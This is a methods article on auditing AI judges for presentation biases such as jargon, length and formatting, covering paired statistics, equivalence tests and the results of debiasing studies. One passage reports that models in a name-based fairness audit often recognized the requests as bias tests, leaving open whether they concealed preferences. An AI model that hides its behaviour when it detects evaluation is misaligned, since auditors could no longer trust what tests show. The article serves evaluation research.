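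A judge that always declares a tie would also pass this test, so Usami and colleagues checked whether the judges picked the better of two different answers as well. The first two Qwen judges fell short on that check when a stricter prompt encouraged ties.

The more revealing test used 60 pairs of answers that met the same checklist requirements in different words and differed in length by no more than five words. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Sometimes the same text won twice, which suggests a stable preference for that text. Sometimes the answer in the same position won twice. In other cases the judge picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other, which the study calls a one-sided commitment.

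The overall rate of apparent preferences combines all three:

share of pairs won twice by the same text + share won twice by the same slot + ½ × share with one-sided commitments.

The last term is halved because only one of the two verdicts named a winner.

| Judge | Same text won twice | Same slot won twice | One-sided commitment | Tie both times | Verdicts naming a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
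| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

Llama and the smaller Qwen judge have almost identical values in the last column but different problems. Llama's preferences were nearly all for a slot, so judging each pair in both orders and averaging would cancel most of them. Averaging would not remove 27 of the smaller Qwen judge's preferences, because the same text won in both orders.

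Those 27 choices may not reflect a stable preference for certain wording. A judge that chose at random would pick the same text in both orders for about half of the pairs and the same slot for the other half, close to the 27 and 32 that Usami and colleagues found. They ran the judges at temperature 0, which makes random choice less likely, but repeated readings in each order would be a better way to rule it out. Some of the 27 choices could also be reasonable, since two answers can meet the same checklist and still differ in clarity.

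Llama's slot preference probably also hid real differences between answers. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, Llama picked the better answer only 61% of the time, compared with 100% for the smaller Qwen judge and 94% for the larger one. When one answer met five more requirements, all three judges always picked it.

Llama declared a tie for all 40 exact duplicates of ordinary text but for none of the 60 reworded pairs, so a zero on exact duplicates is weak evidence of how a judge will treat paraphrases. A judge can detect that two texts match word for word without assessing either of them. With a paraphrase, it has to recognize that the differences don't matter, which is the ability a presentation audit is meant to test.

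Some judges do have this ability, at least for simple computer code. Usami and colleagues gave three other judges 96 pairs of differently written functions that produced the same output for every permitted input. All three declared a tie for every pair, in both orders and under both prompts. But the prompts defined exactly what counted as better and told the judges to ignore style, length and efficiency. A program had also checked that the functions were equivalent, which can't be done for two speeches.

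### Reversing the scoring scale

The same repeat-run baseline is useful when the auditor changes the judge's instructions rather than the texts. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scoring scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. A judge that follows the meaning of the scale should give an excellent answer a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed one. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 converts it to the normal scale, where the two scores should agree.

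Each judge scored every text on the normal scale, on the reversed scale, and on the normal scale again. The study then subtracted the agreement between the normal scores and the converted reversed-scale scores from the agreement between the two normal runs. A positive difference, which the study calls a deficit, means that reversing the scale changed more scores than repeating the normal scale did.

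Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five sets of texts, for a total of 35 combinations. The deficit was positive in 34 combinations and exactly zero in the other. It exceeded the study's threshold of 2 percentage points in 30, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 25 of those 30.

Accounting for the same-scale baseline changed which judges looked reliable. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 seemed about equally robust, giving the same score on both scales 80.8% and 81.9% of the time. But when the scale stayed the same, Gemma repeated its score 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 86.2% of the time. Changing the scale therefore reduced agreement by 16.9 points for Gemma and 4.2 for GPT-5.4.

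Gemma is probably more sensitive to the scale, but the size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-5.4's scores change more often even without the reversal, which can hide part of the reversal's effect, as the table of win rates illustrates. Kim and colleagues say that the deficit doesn't separate the causes of disagreement. As a check, they also had GPT-4o-mini repeat the reversed scoring. It agreed with itself 90.2% of the time on the normal scale, 86.6% on the reversed scale and 65.0% across the two. Using the average of the two repeat rates as the baseline lowered its deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 points, so most of the excess remained. Some of that excess may come from confusion about an unusual scale rather than attraction to particular numbers.

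Repeat runs are just as important for testing a remedy. Kim and colleagues tried averaging the normal score with the converted one. This raised accuracy over a single normal score in 17 of 21 tests that had a known better answer. But averaging any two scores reduces noise, so they also compared the mixed average with averages of two scores from the same scale, using four judges on all five sets of texts. Mixing the scales was clearly better than using the normal scale twice in 4 of the 20 combinations of judge and text set, and clearly worse in 2. It was never clearly better than using the reversed scale twice.

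## Estimating the verdict shift and its uncertainty

An auditor who has measured the noise floor and balanced the speaking order still has only a sample of debates. Another sample would give a somewhat different net verdict shift, so the auditor has to work out how far the estimate could be from the true value.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge reads each of 200 debates twice, once in its original form and once with one side's speech rewritten in jargon. In the rewritten version, 18 verdicts switch to the side with the jargon, 6 switch away from it, and 176 stay the same. The net shift is (18 − 6)/200, or 6 percentage points.

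With *a* verdicts moving towards the restyled side and *b* away in *n* debates, the standard error of the net shift is

SE = √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The standard error here is √(24 − 0.72)/200, or 2.4 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points. Jargon probably helps, but the advantage could be trivial or very large.

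McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the verdicts that changed. If jargon has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, so the 24 changes should behave like 24 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is

p = 2 × [C(24, 18) + C(24, 19) + … + C(24, 24)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.02,

where C(24, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 24 changes. Random noise in the judge's verdicts widens the interval but doesn't invalidate the test.

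The p-value does not depend on the 176 unchanged verdicts. If the same 18 and 6 changes had occurred in 2,000 debates, the p-value would still be 0.02, but the net shift would be only 0.6 points. The interval is therefore more informative than the p-value.

Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. If the plain and jargon versions had come from two different sets of 200 debates, with win rates of 50% and 56%, the interval would have run from about −4 to 16 points. Experiments in which each person reads only one version also lose this precision.

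The standard error formula is unreliable when very few verdicts change. If none of the 200 verdicts changed, the formula would give an interval of zero width, yet a judge that changes 1.5% of its verdicts in the long run has about a 5% chance of changing none in 200.

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) deals with this by reporting a second, more cautious interval. Its audit compares a model's accuracy on published test questions and on rewrites of them, to test whether the model has an advantage on the published wording. The cautious interval assumes only that the debates (questions, in *CleanScore*) are a random sample and that each difference lies between −1 and 1. It extends √(2 ln(2/0.05)/*n*) either side of the estimate. For 200 debates that is 19 points, so the interval for jargon would run from −13 to 25. The method is valid at any sample size, but in an audit this small the interval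 is so wide that it is nearly useless.

### No significant effect is not the same as no effect

Suppose the developer trains the judge to ignore jargon, and the auditor repeats the test on the same debates. This time 9 verdicts move towards the restyled side and 7 move away. The net shift is 1 point, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.80.

Jargon may still affect the debiased judge. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 5 points, so the true shift could be almost as large as the 6 points estimated before debiasing.

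*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of whether AI judges notice outdated documents, fixes the wording of its conclusions in advance to avoid treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. If a test for deference to an official record is not significant, the conclusion is "We found no evidence of deference", and never that the judge does not defer. A non-significant difference can still be large. After the study dropped test cases with flawed answer keys, two differences of 47 and 45 points for a Gemma model were no longer significant, with corrected p-values of 0.083.

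To claim that any remaining effect is negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses an *equivalence margin*, the size below which a shift counts as negligible. One test then checks whether the data rule out a shift at or above the margin, and another checks whether they rule out an equally large shift in the opposite direction. If each uses a 5% significance level, both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

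For the debiased judge, the 90% interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3 points. This lies within ±5 points but extends beyond ±3, so the auditor can say that jargon moves the win rate by less than 5 points, but not that the shift is less than 3.

The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the verdicts, since anyone who already knows the result is 4.3 can make the judge pass by setting the margin at 5. The right margin depends on how the judge will be used. A 4-point advantage for jargon may be tolerable if the judge will decide a few dozen debates. If the judge will be used to train debaters, training would reward them for exploiting that advantage, so a smaller margin seems appropriate.

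Debiasing can't be said to have reduced the effect of jargon just because the effect was significant before it and not afterwards. The estimated shift fell by 5 points, but if the two audits had used separate sets of debates, the 95% interval for that reduction would run from about −1 to 11 points, which includes zero. Because both audits used the same debates, the auditor can probably get a tighter interval by calculating how far jargon moved each verdict before and after debiasing, then analyzing the change debate by debate. This requires the individual verdicts, which can't be recovered from the totals of 18, 6, 9 and 7.

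### How many debates an audit needs

For a paired audit, the number of debates needed to detect a net shift *d* when a share *f* of verdicts flip is approximately

*n* = [1.96√*f* + 0.84√(*f* − *d*²)]² / *d*².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the shift is real.

If 12% of verdicts flip, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 375 debates. With 200 debates, the chance of detecting it is slightly better than even. Detecting a 3-point shift takes about 1,045 debates, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift.

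The number of debates needed also grows roughly in proportion to the flip rate, so a noisy judge requires more of them. If 26% of verdicts flip, detecting the 5-point shift takes about 815 debates. Averaging the judge's verdicts over several readings of each version can reduce this number. If the judges are people who each see one version of one debate, and the win rate is near 50%, detecting the same shift takes about 1,560 verdicts on each version.

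An equivalence test needs its own sample-size calculation, because an audit large enough to detect a bias can easily be too small to show that the bias has gone. In the example, 8% of the debiased judge's verdicts flipped. If jargon had no effect, the auditor would need about 760 debates for an 80% chance of showing that the shift is within 3 points. If the true shift were 1 point, as estimated, the auditor would need about 1,240.

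Auditors also lose power when they require more than one test to agree. Opoku and Banahene used questions that no model could have seen to adjust for the possibility that a rewrite is harder than the original. Their rule for claiming an advantage required both the unadjusted and adjusted intervals to exclude zero. When they planted a ten-point advantage, the rule flagged it in only 5% to 11% of audits. An auditor should calculate the power of the whole decision rule.

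A style auditor can often make the adjustment with less effort by applying the same paired test to the jargon version of a speech and a plain paraphrase of it.

### Debates that share a question

The calculations so far assume that the debates are independent. Suppose the 200 debates cover only 40 questions, with five debates on each. If jargon sways the judge in one debate about tax law, it will probably sway the judge in other debates about tax law, so the five debates provide less information than five on unrelated questions.

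With equal groups of *m* debates, the variance of the estimate increases by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the verdict changes in debates on the same question. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the 200 debates are worth about 111 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.2 points, and the interval for the original judge becomes −0.3 to 12.3. The result that looked significant now includes zero. McNemar's test has the same weakness, and its p-value of 0.02 would be too small.

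Repeated readings of one debate have to be grouped in the same way. Reading 40 debates five times each reduces noise within each debate, but the sample size is still 40, not 200.

A simple solution is to resample whole questions. The auditor draws 40 questions at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates the net shift from all the debates on those questions. The auditor repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

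A mixed-effects model deals with clustering by estimating how much the questions differ. A basic version for one judge is

logit P(the restyled side wins) = μ + β*x* + *u*_q + *v*_q*x*,

where logit means log-odds and *x* is 1 for the jargon version and 0 for the original. The term *u*_q allows the judge to favor that side more on some questions than on others, and *v*_q allows jargon to work better on some questions than on others. The average effect of jargon, in log-odds, is β. If the model leaves out *v*_q when the effect really does vary, β will look more certain than it is. With several debates on each question, the model also needs a term for the individual debate.

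These statistical models can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) audited AI models for demographic bias by changing the names on applications. When they analyzed a new sample four times as large as the first, the uncertainty interval was five times wider. Their statistical model had assigned much of the variation to individual names. Each name signalled only one race, so the model could not separate the effect of the name from the effect of race. They switched to a simpler regression that clustered the errors by group of applications, and the interval then narrowed as the sample grew.

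### When several judges take the same test

Auditors often test a debiased judge alongside others, and the judges may differ in severity as well as in their response to style. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve AI judges score the same essays repeatedly and found that their severity differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with the reference scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed this difference. Comparing a judge's scores for two versions of the same text removes the effect of its overall severity, at least when the scores are not near the ends of the scale.

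Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, separate a judge's general leanings from its response to a change in conditions. For item *i*, judge *j* and condition *c*, they model the probability that the judge prefers the first answer as

logit(*p*_ijc) = *a*_j*q*_i + *b*_j + δ_c + κ_jc + ε_ijc.

The panel's underlying preference between the two answers is *q*_i, and *a*_j measures how strongly judge *j* follows it. The judge's overall tendency to choose the first answer is *b*_j. Condition *c* shifts all judges by δ_c and judge *j* by a further κ_jc. Both shifts are zero for the original condition. The residual is ε_ijc.

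Their conditions were changes in answer order and in the judging instructions, but the same equation could describe jargon added to the first answer. Suppose jargon has a shared effect of 0.4. A debiased judge with κ = −0.4 has a total effect of zero, so it doesn't respond to the jargon. A judge with κ = 0.2 has a total effect of 0.6, enough to raise the first answer's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. Reporting only the shared effect would overstate the first judge's response and understate the second's.

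Ba and colleagues fit the model by pulling each κ towards zero, which steadies the estimates when data are scarce. But this also makes a successfully debiased judge look more like the others if most of the panel responds to jargon, and makes a vulnerable judge look better than it is if most of the panel is robust. An auditor who wants to certify one judge should therefore also analyze that judge separately. The model also gives each condition a single effect per judge across all items, so it can miss effects that cancel out between questions.

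Ba and colleagues built the model to identify unreliable panel decisions, and it seems to help. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the panel's majority was wrong in 34% of all cases and in 20% of the half that their risk score rated safest. When four simpler methods were used to choose the safest half, the error rate was 22% to 25%. The risk score also uses the judges' uncertainty and disagreement, so this result doesn't show that the estimated condition effects are accurate.

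*Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits Bayesian versions of such regression models to assess AI graders. A Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values for each effect, which an auditor can compare with an equivalence margin.

### Testing many styles

An auditor who tests only jargon will miss a preference for bullet points, but every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If twelve styles have no effect and the tests are independent, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one looks significant is 46%.

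Suppose an auditor tests five styles and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.023 (for jargon), 0.30 and 0.80. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Only the first style passes, because 0.015 is above 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects it reports. It compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with *k* × 0.05/5, finds the largest *k* that passes, and counts the *k* smallest p-values as significant. The third p-value, 0.023, is below its threshold of 0.03, so the first three styles count as significant, including jargon.

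The more lenient correction is often the better choice for auditing a debiased judge, because a false alarm leads to some follow-up testing, while a missed bias may end up in training. Both kinds of correction make misses more likely, so the auditor should also publish the uncorrected estimates and intervals.

Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the claim is that the judge is robust to all five styles, because every style has to pass its own test and adding styles only makes that harder. An auditor who tests five styles and claims robustness only for the two that passed does need a correction.

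Testing combinations of styles increases the number of tests further, since twelve styles form 66 pairs. If jargon adds 4 points and a confident tone adds 3, using both should add about 7 even without any interaction between them. An auditor who reports an interaction whenever a pair has a larger effect than either style alone will therefore report one for almost every pair.

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in audits of social identity, which commonly use that rule. They created 150 datasets in which no two identities interacted. With the usual significance test, the rule flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations in each dataset. Their own method, which compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects and controls the error rate across all 738 tests, flagged an average of 0.09. It also found 84% of the interactions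 they planted, while the usual rule found 32% even with an improved significance test.

### Scores near the end of the scale

That low error rate applied to answers on a continuous scale. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the answers to whole points, their method raised at least one false alarm in 20% of the datasets, and each published alternative they tried did so in at least 73%.

Rounding can make two styles appear to interact when their effects simply add. Suppose a speech deserves 3.0, and jargon and a confident tone each add 0.3. Either style alone raises the score to 3.3, which rounds to 3, while both together raise it to 3.6, which rounds to 4. After rounding, each style seems to have no effect alone, but the two together seem to add a full point.

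The ends of a scale cause a similar problem. Imagine a judge that scores speeches from 1 to 5 and values polish at half a point, whatever the speech:

| | Plain | Polished, without a limit | Polished, as recorded | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speech | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent speech | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

The recorded gains differ by 0.3 only because the excellent speech had less room to improve. The difference is not evidence that polish matters less for excellent speeches.

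This can make a failed attempt at debiasing look successful. If training raised the judge's score for the average speech from 3.0 to 4.8, the recorded effect of polish would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. An auditor who subtracted one effect from the other would conclude that training had removed more than half of the bias, although the judge's preference for polish hadn't changed.

If a judge's scale stops at five points, polish can add at most 0.2 to the reward of a debater whose speeches already score 4.8. For that debater, it makes no difference whether the judge would have given a polished speech 5.3 on a longer scale. But the recorded gain doesn't reliably predict how much polish would add to a weaker speech's score, or what would happen if the developer changed the scale.

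The bottom of a scale can cause the same distortion. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, compares scores in treatment and control conversations. The second judge hardly ever gave a zero, so it scored the controls 1.21 on average, compared with 0.29 from the first judge. Six of the eight main comparisons were significant with the first judge but only four with the second, and some effects changed sign. *CoMPASS* suggests that the second judge may have applied one clause of its instructions too widely.

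The auditor can first report the share of scores at each end of the scale, for each version and each judge, and then repeat the analysis on speeches whose scores had room to move. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which tests how earlier scores influence a judge's new ones, repeated its analysis in this way after finding that scores had fallen. Scores seemed to fall more near the top of the five-point scale. But scores further from the top also fell, by 0.23 points on average (95% interval 0.10 to 0.34), so the ceiling alone could not explain the effect.

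A Tobit model can also account for the limits of the scale. It treats a top score of 5 as "5 or more" and estimates the effect on the underlying scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one in a survey experiment on AI-generated scenarios about policy risks. The scenarios raised the share of people choosing the top answer by 7 to 11 points across seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. Tobit models usually assume that the underlying scores follow a bell curve, which is hard to check because those scores can't be observed.

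An ordered logit model does not treat the scores as evenly spaced numbers. The version in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) assumes that a change in conditions multiplies the odds of exceeding each possible score by the same amount. The many-facet Rasch model recommended in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also includes the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each item. According to that paper, averaging the scores as if they were evenly spaced can reverse the direction of an estimated effect, and collecting more data won't correct the error. None of these models can make an audit informative if nearly every speech gets the same score.

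Win rates are also bounded, at 0% and 100%, and a review of economic methods, *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (2025), recommends logit models for such outcomes. An auditor who compares shifts before and after debiasing can also check whether the conclusion depends on the scale. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compared a model's gain on an easy test, from 17% to 62%, with its gain on real data, from 57% to 66%. The gain on the easy test was clearly larger in percentage points, in log-odds and as a share of errors removed. However, the share of that gain that did not carry over to real data was 79%, 80% and 60% on those three measures.

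### A null result with stated limits

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit is a good example of how to report that a bias did not appear. It varies applicants' names rather than style, but a style audit could use the same methods. In an earlier benchmark about charitable aid, AI models favored minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

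Each of the twelve applications in each area appeared under 40 names that signalled race and gender. Five AI models rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four, in 40,726 requests including follow-up tests. None of the 36 planned contrasts (three areas by four demographic comparisons by three kinds of question) was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

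This alone would have been weak evidence. The main test compared the effect of a Black-sounding name in hiring between rating and ranking, and its interval was wide enough to include a reversal as large as the published one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore set equivalence margins of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places in the ranking, equal to effects in the earlier benchmark.

In hiring, Black-sounding names raised ratings by 0.047 points, and the equivalence test bounded the effect at 0.084, just inside the margin. The first ranking results were too imprecise, so the researchers added 600 groups of applications to the original 150, which bounded any ranking penalty at 0.052 places. They disclose that they decided to add the data after seeing the first estimate, though they had fixed the margin before running the extension. For rankings in lending and triage, the smallest effects the audit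 could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places. A penalty of the published size could still exist there, and the paper does not claim to rule it out.

The margins show only that the effects are smaller than the published ones. In lending, Black-sounding names raised ratings by 0.045 points, with an uncorrected interval of 0.016 to 0.074. The p-value is about 0.002, but with 36 tests the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0014 to pass correction by itself. The most natural reading is that a small advantage probably exists, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their rating results fit this.

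They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether the analysis would find them:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detects the two larger disparities. It can't distinguish the smaller two from zero, and the disputed 0.067 falls between them. In a debate audit, the auditor could plant an effect by switching a known share of recorded verdicts to the restyled side. This would test the statistics but not the rewrites. For a fuller test, the auditor could instruct a copy of the judge to favor jargon slightly and then audit that copy.

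Planted effects can also show what the comparison misses. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on test questions, so they knew that the models had an unfair advantage. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording, but also by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two wordings detects only the 6-point difference. Style audits likewise can't detect a judge's response to anything that both versions share. If the judge is swayed by fluent prose, and both the plain speech and the jargon are fluent, the comparison won't reveal that preference.

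A judge may also recognize the test. When the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested saw the same application under four names, they always ranked the four candidates equally. When asked an open question about the request's purpose, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied every group of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and called those fairness tests equally often. The audit can't show whether the models recognized a test and hid a preference, or tied the applications because they were otherwise identical. Either way, such comparisons give no estimate of bias, so the ranking results came from groups in which the applications also differed in quality.

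How an auditor asks about recognition also affects the answers. When given a list of possible purposes, the models called 70% of the disguised groups fairness tests, but they also said this of 74% of the groups with no demographic contrast. When asked an open question, they mentioned fairness or bias in only 2% of answers about the disguised groups. A debate judge that reads one version at a time has fewer clues than a model looking at four copies, but one speech full of strange jargon might still reveal the test. An auditor can ask the judge whether it recognized a test in a separate session, and include ordinary debates for comparison.

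Vohra and Ravikiran came close to reporting a false effect. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of hiring applications, Black-sounding names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points under one wording. But the schedule for that subset happened to assign Black-sounding names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, against 3.39 for those with White-sounding names. Comparing ratings of the same applications reduced the effect of the new wording to −0.01. A style auditor could make the same mistake by discarding rewrites that fail a quality check and then comparing the rest with all the original speeches, including those whose rewrites were discarded.

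## What tests of debiased judges have found

Few studies of debiased judges are as careful as Vohra and Ravikiran's audit. Most report a single measure before and after debiasing. One study counts agreement with human verdicts, another counts correct verdicts that become wrong when the text is altered, and a third reports accuracy on altered texts alone. Gains on different measures can't be compared, and some measures improve even when a judge has only swapped one bias for its opposite.

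### Better agreement with people, but not less bias

*Judging the Judges* compares nine prompting strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline, on five AI judges. Its main results cover four of the debiasing strategies:

- judging each pair twice with the answers swapped, and declaring a tie if the verdicts disagree
- scoring both answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness
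- reasoning step by step before the verdict
- a combination of all three

Each judge compared 400 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already judged. Of the 20 combinations of judge and strategy, five agreed with people significantly more often than the plain prompt did. Three of those gains remain significant after Holm's correction in the paper's main regression. The combined strategy raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's to 65.2%. With McNemar's test, the gain from step-by-step reasoning has a p-value of 0.004 and isn't significant after correction, which may be why the paper counts three significant gains in some places and two in others.

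A judge can agree with people more often without responding less to presentation. When the judges compared the same content in Markdown and in prose, Claude's net preference for Markdown rose from 68 points under the plain prompt to 73 under the combined strategy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed, from 76 to 74. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the preference to 49 points for Claude and 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both judges still strongly favored Markdown.

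The strategies mostly made length bias worse. The table gives each judge's net preference for the longer answer, in percentage points, on the 50 pairs described earlier in which one answer was an expanded version of the other.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +44 | +46 | +56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +40 | +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +32 | +36 |
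| GPT-4o | −4 | +26 | +28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +6 | +14 |

With 50 pairs, many of these changes could be due to chance. But the combined strategy moved four of the five judges towards longer answers, and GPT-4o went from nearly neutral to clearly preferring them. A developer who chose the strategy with the best agreement would probably get a judge that rewards padding more than it did before.

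Some of the gain in agreement may also come from ties. People declared a tie in 24% of the 400 pairs, while four of the judges did so in 3% or 4% under the plain prompt. Counting a pair as a tie when a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed raised those judges' tie rates to 13–21%, and some of the new ties matched the human verdict.

The same rule lowers accuracy when one answer is clearly better. The study also tested it on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a test set in which the worse answer is superficially appealing and a tie is always wrong. Judging in both orders reduced accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama. All three drops remain statistically significant after correction.

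Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%. This is the study's most encouraging result for debiasing, because the worse answers in LLMBar were chosen to look good. But Claude may simply have become better at finding mistakes, rather than less swayed by appearance. Separating the two explanations would have required versions of the same answers without the superficial appeal.

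### Warning the judge about a particular bias

A general request to be objective doesn't seem to be enough to debias a judge. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from a prompt that already told judges to avoid "any potential bias". One remedy they then tried was a warning that names and describes the bias being tested. The other was self-critique, in which the judge checks its own verdict for that bias and then decides again.

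They tested three judges on seven biases, with 500 cases for each. Three of the tests were new. In these, a Llama model rewrote the wrong answer to include fabricated citations, confident language or professional formatting, and made the correct answer plainer or more hesitant. The judges' accuracy on the altered pairs was:

| Added to the wrong answer | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
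|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Confident language | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Professional formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
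| | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The warning helped most against fabricated citations and did not help against formatting. Self-critique was more consistent, improving 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias across all seven biases, though often by only a point or two. It also gives the judge a second look at the answers, so some of the benefit may not come from considering bias. A control in which the judge simply reconsidered its verdict would have helped test this.

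Self-critique was less effective against citations because the judge tended to rationalize its choice. Of the 106 cases that Claude first got wrong, self-critique corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. One question asked what link a notorious 1998 paper on autism had confirmed. In its critique, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent, but it concluded that it had preferred the answer citing the paper for its relevance, not its authority, and kept the wrong verdict.

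These tests have the same weakness as padding only the flawed answer, because a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on the citation test. The warning is to ignore both the presence and the absence of references, but the test can't show whether judges complied. To check this, Yin and colleagues would have needed to report accuracy when the correct answer had the citations and when neither answer did.

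The same study also tested a model that other researchers had trained to detect four of the seven biases. On the three biases it had not been trained to detect, its advice lowered accuracy in five of nine combinations, by up to 2.6 points. The losses are small, but they fit the concern that a trained correction may not work on styles outside its training data.

### Training on misleading examples

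Training can change a judge much more than prompting does. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a test of twelve biases, from pairs of answers that people had ranked. For the seven biases that concern style, a model added a feature such as length, citations or flattery to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the alteration. Unlike the flip rate, it doesn't count verdicts that change from wrong to right.

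To debias a judge, they had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers that prominently displayed the features. They then used reinforcement learning to train a judge, which writes out its reasoning, to choose the correct answer over these wrong ones. They also trained reward models to score the correct answer higher.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
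|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| | Without the misleading answers | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| | With them | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | Without the misleading answers | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| | With them | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | Without the misleading answers | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| | With them | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

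The right comparison for Qwen's written verdicts is 20.7% against 10.8%, because ordinary training had already removed some of the vulnerability. For the reward models, the training method changed along with the data, but when Zhou and colleagues kept the method fixed, training on the misleading answers still cut Qwen's figure from 33.3% to 14.4%.

These reductions are large, but all three debiased judges are also five to seven points more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals. If a judge ignored presentation and the alterations left the content the same, the two figures should be about equal. The judges probably learned to penalize answers that display the features. In the training data, the answer that displays a stylistic feature is always wrong, and the test follows the same pattern for style, so penalizing the feature raises accuracy. By the rates in the table, the alterations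 turned roughly 590 of Qwen's wrong verdicts right and about 350 of its right verdicts wrong.

The alterations may also have lowered the quality of some of the worse answers, for example by adding false details. Part of the extra accuracy would then come from a wider gap in quality. Two annotators checked 100 of the altered pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97, but they didn't check whether the gap had widened. Adding the feature to the better answer would show whether the judges have learned to ignore it or to penalize it.

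Training with the misleading answers modestly lowered Qwen's scores on two general tests of judges. It scored 49.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 53.4% after the same training without those answers, and 59.3% on RM-Bench, compared with 61.8%. Using as many misleading pairs as ordinary ones lowered its score on another test, RMB, from 61.6% to 53.2% and did not make it any more robust.

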